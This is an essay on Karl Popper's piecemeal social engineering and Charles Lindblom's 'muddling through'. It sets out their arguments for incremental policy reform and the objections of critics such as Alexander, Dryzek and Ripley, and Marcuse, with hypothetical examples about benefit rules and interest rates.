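# Piecemeal Social Engineering and Muddling Through: Correcting Policy Mistakes by Small Steps

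## What Popper and Lindblom were arguing against

Piecemeal social engineering is the philosopher Karl Popper's term for reforming one institution at a time, watching the results and correcting mistakes. "Muddling through" is what Charles Lindblom, an American economist and political scientist, called a similar habit among officials, who compare a few policies close to the present one, choose among them and return to the problem later. Both are forms of incrementalism, the view that policy should usually change by small steps that governments revise as they see the results. Popper wrote in New Zealand during the Second World War and Lindblom at Yale in the 1950s, and they had quite different opponents. But both assumed that nobody can foresee the full results of a large change in policy, so a government needs some way to discover its mistakes while it can still undo them.

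### Popper and the blueprint

Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna and was briefly a communist as a teenager. In 1919 he saw unarmed young socialists shot dead during a demonstration that communists had engineered. According to Watkins (1997), in *Karl Raimund Popper*, the episode turned him against Marxism, with its belief that progress requires revolutionary violence, more than against the police. He remained a socialist for a time. *The Development of Popper's Political Philosophy* (2013) quotes a 1967 letter in which he traced his views on piecemeal engineering to about 1922, when he first noticed the problem of bureaucracy and found that none of his socialist friends cared about it. The idea is therefore much older than the Second World War, and also older than the 1934 book on scientific method that made his name, in which he argued that scientists cannot prove their theories and can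 only test them in ways that might refute them.

Popper's parents were of Jewish descent, and he had no hope of a university post in Austria. He took a lectureship in Christchurch and arrived in March 1937. In a preface quoted in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies* (Kierstead, 2019), he recalled making the final decision to write a political book a year later, on the day he heard that Hitler had invaded Austria. He worked on it into 1943 while doing all the philosophy teaching himself. The college regarded research as time stolen from teaching, and he had to pay for his own typing paper.

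During this period Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism*, on the methods of the social sciences. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* began as a short section of that work that briefly mentioned Plato and then, in Watkins's account, kept growing. Popper called the pair his "war effort". He was impatient to get *The Open Society* into print, partly because he thought it could contribute to the discussion of how to rebuild after the war.

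In both works, Popper argues against the utopian engineer, who wants to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He had already set out this opponent's reasoning in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints in full. The argument is that rational action needs an aim, and partial aims are only means to a final one. On this view, anyone who pursues partial aims without knowing the final one may be walking in the wrong direction, so a rational politician must settle what the ideal state looks like, at least in outline, before taking any practical step. Popper admitted that this argument is convincing and attractive, and thought that made it more dangerous. He replied that knowledge of facts has to come from experience, and nobody has experience of redesigning an entire society.

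Who actually held the view he attacked? Popper named Plato at great length, but he was vague about his contemporaries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls this reluctance surprising, and points out that modern readers will naturally think of Stalin's five-year plans and the collectivisation of Soviet farms. Yet when Popper wrote these works he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. In the 1940 lecture he even remarked that the piecemeal method was the only one to have succeeded anywhere, "Russia included". He later became an outspoken opponent of Soviet communism and dedicated the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny. This is an awkward fact for anyone who wants to use his distinction as a sorting device, because the man who drew it put the century's most obvious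 example in the wrong box. (The full horrors were not yet widely known, which is some excuse.)

Marx is a complicated target because he himself derided designs for a socialist system as "utopian". Popper's main charge against him was historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end. Strictly, a historicist should think planning pointless, since the end will come anyway. Popper called the alliance between historicism and utopian engineering "somewhat strange", and attributed it to their shared vision of a final ideal state and their habit of treating society as a single whole.

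Popper objected to a method of reform, not to government action or ambitious goals. *The Development of Popper's Political Philosophy* describes *The Open Society* as strongly social democratic in sentiment and notes that he was scathing about defenders of laissez-faire. The 1940 lecture ends with a list of urgent tasks that includes avoiding unemployment, helping the sick and preventing war.

### Lindblom and the complete analysis

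Lindblom's opponents were milder than Popper's. They were economists and students of administration who wanted government to think more carefully. Their ideal, which he later called synoptic analysis, was to try to cover all goals, options and consequences before making a decision. In *The Science of 'Muddling' Through*, Lindblom (1959) showed what this would demand by imagining an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official lists every relevant value in order of importance, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and works out how much of each is worth how much of every other. He then sets out all possible policies, including abolishing markets and abolishing all public controls. Finally, he uses economic theory to compare them and picks the one that scores highest.

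The recommendations of the time did point in this direction. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, drew a list of them from Arthur Smithies's 1955 study of the American federal budget. Government should define its objectives as clearly as possible and hold back final spending decisions until it can consider every claim on the budget together, and Congress should review the budget as a whole. In practice, separate subcommittees looked at separate segments, Congress passed a series of appropriations bills and never enacted the budget as a whole, and tax decisions fell entirely outside the budget process.

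Economists saw these practices as defects. Lindblom objected that nobody had shown they did harm. Critics had compared them with an idea of rational thought that people acquire from solving small problems of their own, and had taken the mismatch as proof. He doubted that this idea fits a government, whose budget document alone ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and covered $70 billion of spending. Dividing the work among committees eases the limits on what people can grasp but does not remove them, since someone still has to coordinate the parts and each committee develops its own goals. Officials also have no agreed list of objectives. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, another as a means to full employment. They can vote for the same tax cut, and Lindblom thought it would be foolish, and possibly dangerous to political stability, to make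 them agree on a philosophy first.

Lindblom's descriptions of Congress were familiar ones, and he relied on Smithies for them. He said his larger claim, that thousands of important comparisons never get made, could easily be documented, and that he would like to see research document it. He called it only "quite possible" that trying for a more comprehensive overview might make decisions worse, though this is the conclusion that matters most for reformers. The 1961 essay makes a good case that the synoptic ideal lacked proof, but it does not measure how governments perform when they try to approach that ideal.

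### The loop

In place of the blueprint and the complete analysis, both men recommended much the same cycle of making a limited change, observing where the result differs from what was wanted, correcting it, and repeating the process. In the 1940 lecture, Popper described this as altering one institution at a time, with "repeated experiments and continuous readjustments". He compared the reformer to a mechanical engineer, who can draw up plans for a whole factory only because earlier engineers made all kinds of mistakes on models and older factories and corrected them one by one. For Lindblom, policy is "made and re-made endlessly", and what people want from it changes along the way.

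Lindblom gave four reasons why moving by small steps avoids serious lasting mistakes, in a passage of his 1959 article that the blog post *Succession of Comparisons (5b)* (2012) reproduces. Past steps give the policy-maker knowledge about the likely results of similar ones. He never needs to make a jump that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because he does not expect any one decision to settle the matter. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last. And he can often repair an error fairly quickly, more quickly than if he took larger steps further apart. The first three reasons concern learning, and the last concerns repair. A government could fail at either one separately, since it might see a mistake and be unable to undo it, or be able to undo it and never learn that anything was wrong.

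Popper worried more that a ruler who discourages criticism will not easily learn of complaints about his measures, however good his intentions. He hoped the piecemeal method might one day produce politicians who look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away, though he did not predict that it would.

### Step size, feedback delay and reversibility

Three quantities determine how much harm a mistake does before the loop catches it. A hypothetical benefit rule illustrates all three. Suppose a welfare agency switches from yearly to monthly earnings reports for people who receive a housing benefit, and stops payments to anyone who misses the deadline. The drafters forgot that some employers issue payslips late, so their workers miss the deadline and lose money they are entitled to.

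Step size is how much a single decision changes, measured by the people, money or rules it affects. If the agency starts with one district of 4,000 recipients, and 5 per cent of them have late payslips, 200 households lose their benefit. If it starts with the whole country, which has 400,000 recipients, 20,000 households lose it. The wording of the rule is the same in both cases. Because a small change in wording can affect many households, it matters to say which measure one is using.

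Feedback delay is the time between a mistaken action and the moment someone notices and stops it. The households know at once, but the delay lasts until somebody with authority learns of the problem and suspends the rule. If that takes three months, the 200 households in the trial district miss 600 payments; if it takes a year, they miss 2,400. An agency that understands its error in the second week but cannot change its software until the sixth month has a feedback delay of six months.

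Reversibility is how far, and at what cost, the agency can restore the earlier state. It can bring back the annual report with a circular and repay the missing money with a bank transfer, but it cannot give an evicted family back their flat. Most of the damage can be reversed in the first month and less of it by the twelfth, so reversibility depends partly on delay as well as on the rule. Robert Dahl and Lindblom listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism in 1953. *Assessing incrementalism* counts it among the theory's basic assumptions and finds that later work on path dependency (the way early choices can make later ones hard to change) has challenged it.

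### Where the two arguments differ

Popper argued from a theory of knowledge. He held that all knowledge is conjecture and that people improve it by finding and removing errors, so a government that wants to improve anything must act in ways that make its errors visible. This is advice, and its merit does not depend on whether any government has followed it. Lindblom gave advice too, but he also claimed to describe what officials already do. He wrote that the administrator whom theorists accuse of flying by the seat of his pants "is often in fact practicing a systematic method", though he conceded that some are practising no method at all. The description and the advice need different evidence. A survey showing that most officials muddle through would support the description without showing that they ought to. If governments made a run of bold and sudden reforms, that would be evidence against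 the description but not against the advice. Later critics did not always distinguish the two claims, and Lindblom's own wording did not clearly separate them.

Popper and Lindblom also differed over scientific method, though less than it seems, because they meant different things by the term. Popper wanted to bring scientific method into politics, by which he meant a readiness to learn from mistakes. Lindblom took it to mean the search for general theories from which to derive a policy, and he complained that theorists ask the administrator to follow "the best canons of the scientific method" when the administrator knows that modest comparisons will work better.

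Popper and Lindblom judge the size of a reform differently. Popper looks at whether it changes a single institution, and his examples include health insurance, a new kind of taxation and educational reform, while Lindblom looks at how far it departs from present policy. A country that sets up national health insurance where none existed has changed one institution, so Popper could call the reform piecemeal, but it is hardly incremental on Lindblom's 1959 account because it moves a long way from the previous policy. The earlier definition by Dahl and Lindblom also allowed larger changes, provided people know about as much about their consequences as about those of the existing arrangement. Under that definition, the test is how much people know, and the size of a change is only a rough guide to that. Popper might well have agreed, since *The Development of Popper's Political Philosophy* finds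 him open to quite radical experiments as long as they are carried out in a genuinely tentative spirit.

### Chronology

Lindblom never produced a single definitive statement of his ideas, and *Assessing incrementalism* calls the 1959 article "a moving target" because he kept publishing different versions of it. According to Gregory, Lindblom used the label "successive limited comparisons" in 1959 and "disjointed incrementalism" in his 1963 book with David Braybrooke, for a fuller method that combines several ways of simplifying a problem, including comparing small changes. The 1959 article remains the one that people read. *Incrementalism*, a later assessment, counts more than 40 anthologies that reprint it and 8,431 citations on Google Scholar by March 2014. It also judges that disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy, while its main shortcuts thrive in many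 applied fields. Popper's lecture reached most readers only when Jeremy Shearmur and Piers Norris Turner collected it with two others from the same year in Popper, *After The Open Society*.

| Year | Work | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Popper, "Ideal and Reality in Society" (lecture, New Zealand) | Contrasts the utopian with the piecemeal engineer |
| 1944 | Popper, *The Poverty of Historicism* (book edition 1957) | Applies the contrast to the methods of social science |
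| 1945 | Popper, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* | Joins piecemeal engineering to a defence of democracy |
| 1953 | Dahl and Lindblom, *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* | Defines incrementalism and lists its advantages |
| 1959 | Lindblom, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" | Contrasts synoptic analysis with successive limited comparisons |
| 1963 | Braybrooke and Lindblom, *A Strategy of Decision* | Sets out disjointed incrementalism |
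| 1979 | Lindblom's reply to his critics | Restates the method, with more doubt about who dominates decisions |

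## Popper's case for changing one institution at a time

Popper first argued for piecemeal engineering in the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reprints, and he reused much of its wording in chapter 9 of *The Open Society*. *The Poverty of Historicism* makes the same argument with some important qualifications. He never numbered his premises, but they are roughly as follows.

1. People learn what a social measure does only from experience of measures of that kind.
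2. Nobody has experience of rebuilding a whole society.
3. When a government changes one institution and leaves the rest alone, people can trace the effects of the change. When it changes everything together, they cannot.
4. Rebuilding a society hurts many people for many years, so the planners have to silence complaints, and then they cannot find out what has gone wrong.
5. The work takes so long that people's ideals change before anyone finishes it.
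6. The sacrifices people have made for the plan bind them to it, even when it is failing.
7. People agree more readily on which evils are urgent than on what an ideal society would look like.

He concluded that a government should pick an urgent evil, alter one institution to reduce it, and look at the results before altering another.

Some of these premises could be false without undermining the rest. The points about experience and tracing would count against a utopian plan even if the people carrying it out were perfectly good, while those about complaints, ideals and sacrifices depend on how people behave when they hold power or have suffered for a cause. Someone could also reject all of Popper's claims about evils and still think it wise to reform one institution at a time.

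### What nobody has experience of

Popper wrote that "we cannot possess" the knowledge that large-scale planning requires, because we have too little practical experience of such planning. In *We can work it out*, a chapter of his LSE Press book *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) points out that a lack of experience doesn't make the knowledge impossible to get, since a government could gain that experience. Alexander still thinks Popper was right, because Soviet planners spent decades trying to acquire the knowledge and failed. He takes two examples from a 1992 BBC documentary. Soviet funeral directors received a quota of coffins based on predicted deaths, and if the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, they had to make the other 200 anyway. Factories made chandeliers so heavy that they were in danger of pulling out of the ceiling, because the planners measured success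 by the amount of raw material used.

In both stories, people had the experience they needed to recognize the mistake but no good way of acting on what they knew. Anyone in the coffin workshop could see the surplus, and by 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was himself complaining about the chandeliers.

Popper had a better argument for "cannot", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its account of his attack on historical prophecy. The growth of knowledge affects what happens in a society, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it. A forty-year plan therefore has to allow for inventions and ideas that don't exist yet. A two-year reform of unemployment insurance faces the same difficulty, but far fewer new inventions and ideas can appear in two years.

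Popper argued that engineers can plan a whole factory in advance only because earlier mistakes on similar projects have taught them how. He expected advocates of redesigning society all at once to cite mechanical engineers in their defense. He added that no manufacturer would put a new engine into production from a blueprint alone, even one by the greatest expert, without first building a model and adjusting it.

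This comparison suggests that governments might one day learn enough from small reforms to design something much larger, just as engineers eventually learned enough from small improvements to design a factory. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, points out that Popper's wording allows for this, since he says that the necessary knowledge does not exist "at present" and that we should reform little by little "until we have more experience". The comparison also makes social reform look safer than it is, because an engineer can run a prototype until it breaks and throw it away, but people have to live in a reformed society while the reformers find out what is wrong with it.

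Popper thought that rebuilding society from a utopian plan would not avoid the slow work of piecemeal reform. He expected the new society to be full of errors. Its planners could correct them one by one, which would be piecemeal engineering after a violent and unnecessary upheaval, or they could destroy everything and start again with no better prospects. Philosophy Now's *The Open Society Revisited* also argues that people who attempt holistic engineering end up doing the piecemeal kind. But the upheaval was unnecessary only if small steps could have achieved the same result, and Popper assumes this more than he argues for it.

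### Small experiments in a full-sized society

Popper's utopian engineer can fairly reply that, if knowledge comes only from experience, we can learn the effects of large social changes only by trying them. A trial of socialism in one factory or village would reveal little about socialism in a whole country.

Popper agreed about the village. Reformers want to know how a measure works under normal social conditions, and an isolated village does not provide them. But he thought that his opponent could imagine a modest experiment only as the total rebuilding of a tiny society. A government can instead change a single thing in the middle of the full-sized one. A new kind of life insurance, tax or penal reform has repercussions everywhere, yet leaves most of the society as it was. Popper even counted opening a shop or reserving a theatre ticket as a small social experiment. (The theatre ticket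 stretches the word, since hardly anyone who books a seat is testing an idea about society.)

Popper thought people learn most from changing one institution at a time because they can see how it fits with the ones that stayed the same. If evictions rise in the trial district after the housing agency switches to monthly earnings reports, and nothing else has changed there, officials will look at the reports first and soon find the late payslips. But if the government also lifted rent controls, shortened the court procedure for evictions and changed the tax on landlords in the same month, any one of the four measures or any combination of them could be responsible. That makes 15 possible explanations for the rise, and ten simultaneous reforms would make 1,023. In a passage of *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, Popper's engineer carefully compares the results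 he expected with the results he got, and avoids reforms too complex for him to disentangle causes from effects.

Even when an agency makes a single change, tracing its effects takes some work. If a large employer closed in the same month, evictions would rise whatever the agency did. Dryzek and Ripley (1988), in *The Ambitions of Policy Design*, object that reformers need a theory to decide which outside influences to control for and how long to wait before judging the experiment. Yet Popper recommends small experiments because social theory is weak. They are right that tracing effects takes some theory, but suspecting a missed deadline takes much less than forecasting a new social order. The agency can also compare its trial district with similar districts that kept the annual report.

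The American psychologist Donald Campbell, whom Dryzek and Ripley count among Popper's followers, turned this part of the argument into a method for testing public policy. He developed it in a series of papers from 1969 onwards, including *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991), which had circulated unpublished for about twenty years. In Dryzek and Ripley's account, a reform should both relieve a problem and test the theory behind it. The government extends the policy somewhat if the theory survives and otherwise looks for something else.

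### The dictator who hears no complaints

Popper thought that rebuilding a society from a single blueprint requires strong central rule by a few people and so probably leads to dictatorship. Even a kind dictator has trouble hearing complaints, because his subjects are afraid to make them.

A planner who is rebuilding everything finds it harder to learn of his mistakes than an ordinary autocrat does. He expects the work to make many people miserable for years, so he also expects protest and has to ignore much of it to finish. One family writes that the new flats have no running water, and another writes that it wants its old house back. An official with orders to overcome resistance sees both letters as resistance. Popper concluded that a planner who suppresses unreasonable objections will invariably suppress reasonable ones too.

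Rebuilding a society would also take generations, and the planner's successors may not want what he wanted. Alexander illustrates how slow large projects can be with London's Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre railway first proposed in 1919, approved by Parliament in 2008 and opened in 2022. Popper expected the rebuilding itself to make aims change faster, since it would be a time of political and spiritual revolution. If the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and the same may happen to the next aim. Separate reforms are less exposed to this risk. Unemployment insurance, for example, helps people who lose their jobs this year even if later generations want a different kind of society.

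Popper thought the utopian approach could be rescued only by believing in a single unchanging ideal and in rational methods for discovering both the ideal and the best means of reaching it. He doubted that even Plato believed all of this, since Plato relied on the intuition of a chosen few. When two people's intuitions conflict, no argument can settle the matter, and Popper thought they would resort to force.

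Popper's point about sacrifice fits ordinary experience, in which people who have given up a lot for a plan do not like to hear that it was a mistake. By then, powerful interests also depend on the plan's success. But small reforms can bind people too. Dryzek and Ripley give the example of a short stretch of motorway that congests the roads leading to it, so the government has to build more motorway to relieve them. Popper's premise holds better as a claim about degree, that turning back gets harder the more people have sacrificed.

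### Evils before ideals

Popper's engineer looks for and fights the greatest and most urgent evils, and may or may not have an ideal society in mind. (Lindblom, too, preferred moving away from known ills to moving towards distant goals.) Popper's moral reason was that every generation, including the living one, has a claim not to be made unhappy where others can avoid it, and nobody may set that claim aside for the sake of people not yet born. His first practical reason was that people can start on an evil today, while those who wait for the right conditions to build the ideal state can wait indefinitely. His second was that people can reach agreement about evils, since those who suffer can judge for themselves and the rest can hardly claim they would want to change places with them. But almost nobody can judge whether a blueprint for an entire society would work.

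Philosophers call this priority "negative utilitarianism", the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In a paper from the mid-1940s that Cornelissen quotes, Popper wrote that the greatest evils are the most urgent, lesser evils are less so, and positive goods are the least urgent. He thought that music, religion and the enjoyment of work mattered but belonged to private life, and that governments ruin them by forcing them on the public.

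Dryzek and Ripley doubt that agreement about evils is any easier to find. When civil rights became a leading issue in the 1960s, Americans did not agree on what the problem was, even though racial discrimination was an especially clear evil. The coalition behind the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, grew out of depression and war and broke up under the economic troubles of the 1970s. People also disagree about which future to fear. The economist Friedrich Hayek warned that planning leads to serfdom, and Dryzek and Ripley saw the British government of the 1980s restricting trade unions in the name of avoiding serfdom.

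The civil rights case seriously weakens Popper's claim. Black Americans could judge their own suffering perfectly well, but many white Americans still denied it. The comparison holds, since agreement on an ideal society would have been even harder to reach, and the advice to ask those who suffer is still useful. But a preference for fighting evils does not by itself favour small reforms, since abolishing slavery, for example, was an enormous change.

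Cornelissen, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, makes a more philosophical objection. Popper comes close to decisionism, the view that political choices lie beyond rational argument, because he strictly separated facts from decisions. He held that science can establish what a measure will do but not whether anyone ought to want it. His preference for reducing suffering is then also a decision, and he admitted that he could not prove it. Popper answered that people can still work out where each choice is likely to lead, so they need not decide blindly. This doesn't prove that reducing suffering is the right aim, but a government rarely needs such a proof to win support for a health scheme.

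### How large may a piecemeal reform be?

Some of Popper's examples are large, even though the word "piecemeal" and the rule about one institution at a time suggest a limit on size. In the lecture, he wrote in 1940 that setting up institutions to prevent armed aggression between states, "though often branded as Utopian, is not even a very difficult problem".

Popper took up the difficulty in *The Poverty of Historicism*. In the passages that Cornelissen quotes, he concedes that he has set no limit to the scope of a piecemeal approach, and says that the difference lies in the reformer's attitude. The piecemeal engineer has an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the holist "has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary". This distinction is hard to apply to a bill before parliament, because the bill does not reveal its sponsors' attitude. Cornelissen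 observes that it is much less precise than Popper's test for scientific theories, which is whether an experiment could refute them.

Dryzek and Ripley go further and call the distinction between piecemeal and holistic reform irrelevant. They would keep only Popper's demand that everyone, expert or not, should be free to criticise a policy and its effects. A modest reform that officials impose on people and shield from criticism can fail in the same way as a grand one. People can also make the mistake of adopting Popper's caution without his demand for open criticism, as three Chinese scholars did, at least in public, at a conference in Wuhan in 1987. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* reports that they announced they had given up utopian engineering for Popper's piecemeal kind, but that nobody there mentioned what he called the closed society.

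Criticism does seem more basic than small size, but Dryzek and Ripley dismiss the size of a reform too quickly. Even a perfectly open-minded reformer cannot tell which of ten simultaneous changes caused a rise in evictions, and even a free press can only report the rise. On the most defensible reading of Popper, a reform can be any size as long as people can still trace its effects and criticise it. The limit then varies with what they already know, much as it does in Dahl and Lindblom's early definition.

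### Problems that come in sets

Alexander accuses Popper of a false dichotomy between solving single problems and reconstructing the whole social world. He describes a third option, which he calls multifaceted social engineering, in which reformers pick out a set of connected problems and design the remedies together. He compares it to looking over everything in a supermarket to choose the ingredients for one dish. His examples are the New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's Labour government in Britain after 1945. In both cases, the reformers had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail.

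Reforms can achieve more as a set than their separate effects suggest. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 unemployed single parents in a district find work within a year. A training course alone raises the figure to 32, and free childcare alone raises it to 33. Together they raise it to 50, rather than the 35 predicted by adding their separate effects, because parents can attend the course only if someone looks after their children, and childcare alone does not give them the skills that employers want. A government that tries the course, scraps it as a waste of money, and then does the same with childcare will never discover the other 15 jobs. If it keeps the course and adds childcare later, it will see the full effect but may credit childcare with the entire rise from 32 to 50.

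A Popperian can answer this by comparing four districts: one with neither measure, one with the course, one with childcare and one with both. Officials change two institutions at once in the last district, which breaks Popper's rule as worded, but they can still trace the effects, which is the rule's purpose. Ten measures, however, have 1,024 possible combinations, and no country has enough districts to test them all, so somebody has to guess which measures affect one another. Alexander's engineer has to make the same guess, and if he applies the whole package nationally, he has no comparison to check it against.

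Alexander also makes a claim that is harder to reconcile with Popper's view. He pictures possible policies as a landscape, where height represents how well a society is doing. Reformers who only walk uphill stop at the nearest peak, which may be far below the highest one, so he is willing to let things get worse for a while for the sake of an expected later benefit. The Popperian will ask how anyone knows that the benefit will come. During the bad years, a plan that will eventually succeed looks much like one that has failed, and the planner has every reason to say that it will succeed. This is a serious objection to making things worse on the strength of a forecast, but it does not rule out the existence of a higher peak.

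The historical examples fit Popper's view better than Alexander allows. Popper's own list of piecemeal reforms includes health and unemployment insurance and budgeting against depressions, which covers much of what Roosevelt and Attlee did. Parts of their packages could also be reversed separately. After British voters removed Attlee's government in 1951, its successor returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service. The charge of a false dichotomy is fair to chapter 9, where Popper writes as if complete reconstruction were the only alternative to single reforms, but less fair to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he leaves the scope of reform open.

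### Marcuse on the structure of society

The German-American Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse reviewed *The Poverty of Historicism* two years after it appeared as a book. His review, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Partisan Review, 1959), treats Popper's argument about method as really a political one. Popper had claimed that nobody can study or control a whole society, because that would mean grasping all the relations within it, and every new control creates new relations that need controlling in turn. Marcuse replied that nobody has to grasp them all, because a society's basic institutions shape the rest. In his view, an analyst can concentrate on those institutions, and a dictator who holds the key positions controls everything else through them.

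Marcuse thought that the worst evils of his time, such as permanent preparation for war and the manipulation of opinion, came from those basic institutions and had developed in countries with pluralist politics and gradual policies. Removing these evils might require changing the structure of society, which Popper advised against.

A follower of Popper can accept much of Marcuse's argument. If a few institutions shape the rest, reformers know where to start, and they can still change one at a time. Marcuse's claim about which institutions are basic is a conjecture, and reformers can test it by changing one of them and watching the others. He himself wrote that analysts must justify the choice by evidence as well as logic. His point about key positions is also a reason for care, since a mistake there will spread furthest. This reply is weaker if the people who hold those positions can block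 every reform that would threaten them, because then the test never takes place.

Marcuse also rejected Popper's explanation of political terror. His review, published in Spanish as *Notas respecto del problema de las leyes historicas*, attributes the mass killings of the first Soviet five-year plan to forced collectivisation and rapid industrialisation, which the regime imposed on a backward and often hostile population while it armed against foreign enemies. Marcuse saw no need for a philosophy of historical destiny to explain the killings, and he may well be right about that. But he describes a government that inflicted enormous hardship in a hurry and crushed those who objected, which is much what Popper feared from large undertakings. Marcuse's history therefore supports Popper's premise about complaints, though it counts against the charge of historicism.

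In Partisan Review, Marcuse also described Popper's position as a restatement of classical liberalism, with Hayek prominent in the footnotes. Defenders of the free market have found it not liberal enough. Gladish, an independent scholar, argues that Popper's account of how knowledge grows is a good basis for criticising his interventionism and supporting market freedom.

### Who admits the mistake?

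Even when a reform is small, its effects are traceable and the evidence shows that it has failed, somebody in government still has to say so. Dryzek and Ripley point out that piecemeal engineering does little about the self-interest of politicians and officials. In a hierarchy, subordinates slant their reports to make their own performance look good, and superiors use what they know to defend their authority. Democratic ministries therefore have a milder form of the problem Popper saw in dictatorships, where the ruler doesn't hear about his mistakes. An official who runs a failing pilot scheme in one district may have as much to lose from an honest report as a minister does from a national scandal.

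Popper wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In the passages that Cornelissen quotes, he defines democracies as governments that people can get rid of without bloodshed. He did not rely on politicians to look for their own mistakes. If voters can dismiss a minister, his successor can repeal the policy even if the minister never admits that it was a mistake.

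Elections are a poor way to correct a single reform because they make it hard to trace a result to its cause, which Popper thought correction required. Voters have one vote every few years to judge hundreds of measures, and a government that loses office cannot tell from the result whether they objected to the housing rules, the taxes or the prime minister. To correct a single reform, a country needs people such as auditors, judges, journalists and independent researchers who can examine it separately and publish what they find whether or not the minister likes it. It also needs someone with the power to act on their findings.

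## Lindblom's method of comparing a few nearby policies

Lindblom expected rival agencies and interest groups to do most of this checking, because they have something to lose. But his 1959 article starts with a single official who has to make policy on inflation. The synoptic ideal requires this official to rank every value and compare every policy, which is impossible.

In Lindblom's account, such an official instead takes one fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, and perhaps qualifies it with a few others, such as full employment. If pressed, he would quickly admit to ignoring many other values. He then lists the few policies that occur to him, most of them familiar from old controversies. Since he has no theory precise enough to compare their effects, he looks at what similar small steps did in the past. He chooses one policy, expects it to achieve only part of what he wants, and repeats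 the process as conditions and wishes change.

Suppose, for example, that prices are rising by 6 per cent a year and 5 per cent of workers are unemployed. The official expects a half-point rise in interest rates to bring inflation down to 4 per cent and push unemployment up to 5.5 per cent. He expects a full-point rise to bring inflation down to 3 per cent and push unemployment up to 6.5 per cent. To choose between them, he only has to decide whether one point less inflation is worth one point more unemployment at these levels. He can do that without working out what price stability is worth in general.

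### Root and branch

Lindblom called the synoptic method "root", because it means starting again from fundamentals each time, and his official's method "branch", because it means building outwards from present policy. The table below follows his own summary, which appears in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*

| | Root | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Clarify them before studying policies | Choose values and policies together |
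| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for means | Often impossible to separate |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | People agree on it, whatever their ends |
| Completeness | Cover every important factor | Leave out important outcomes, options and values |
| Theory | Rely on it heavily | Compare a succession of small changes |

The official finds out what he values by choosing. If he picks the smaller rise in interest rates now, he might well pick the larger one at 15 per cent inflation, so his choice does not commit him to a rule that jobs matter more than stable prices. To rank his values in advance, he would have to work out how much inflation he would accept to reduce unemployment, at every level of both.

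In *Relations between Means and Ends (2b)* (2012), a blog's repost of part of the 1959 article, Lindblom argues that people can settle their ends before choosing means only to the extent that they agree on values, can reconcile them, and keep giving them the same relative weight as policy changes. Inflation policy rarely meets these conditions. Savers and borrowers want different things, keeping prices stable can put people out of work, and each extra point of unemployment worries the official more than the last. So when he sets an interest rate, he is choosing a means and deciding how much unemployment to accept at the same time. He then has no prior goal to measure the result against, and needs another way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

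### Agreement as a test

Lindblom argues in *The Test of 'Good' Policy (3b)* (2012) that the test of a good policy is whether people agree on it, which they can do while disagreeing about its purpose. For example, Congress kept agreeing to extend old age insurance. He cites a suggestion that liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions. Labor mediators similarly reported that employers and unions who could not agree on criteria for a fair settlement could still agree on a particular settlement. Lindblom concludes that an official may reasonably defend a policy without being able to name the goal it serves.

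Lindblom treated agreement on a policy as evidence that the policy is good. He argued that objectives have no ultimate validity except that people agree on them, so the synoptic analyst also depends on agreement, and objectives are harder to agree on than policies. Anyone who thinks some goals are right whatever people think of them will reject that premise, but a more modest argument doesn't need it. If a trade union, an employers' federation and the treasury all accept the half-point rise, people looking for different faults have each examined it and found it tolerable. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same mistaken forecast, or if the people who will bear the cost took no part.

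Such agreement can also make it harder to recognize a mistake later. If Congress extends old age insurance and the unions keep demanding private pensions as strongly as before, liberals will call the policy a success and conservatives will call it a failure, and both will be right by their own standards. Lindblom held that critics can show a policy to be mistaken only by arguing that another is preferable, so the two sides need only agree on the next change. If no change appeals to both, the policy stays in place even though half its supporters think it has failed. Popper's engineer avoids some of this trouble by comparing the results he got with those he expected. Lindblom's partisans could do the same, each with their own list of expectations.

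### What the official leaves out

No official can trace all the effects of even one policy. In *Non-Comprehensive Analysis (4b)* (2012), Lindblom gives the example of the soil bank, an American programme that paid farmers to take land out of production. A change in farm incomes might affect how many people move to the cities. This might loosen family ties, which might force changes in social security and then in taxes. The programme might also shift crop prices abroad and so affect relations with the Soviet Union.

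He therefore recommended looking only at policies close to the present one. If a government has ten instruments for controlling inflation and each has five possible settings, it can combine them in 9,765,625 ways. If the official considers moving only one instrument up or down by one setting, he has at most 20 changes to study. He can also study each one less thoroughly, because he needs to know only how its consequences differ from those of present policy. Both of his interest-rate rises leave the same tariffs and farm supports in place, so he can ignore their effects on prices. This shortcut fails if a rate rise alters how the other policies work, for instance by bankrupting farms that the supports had only just kept in business. A small rise is less likely to do that than a large one.

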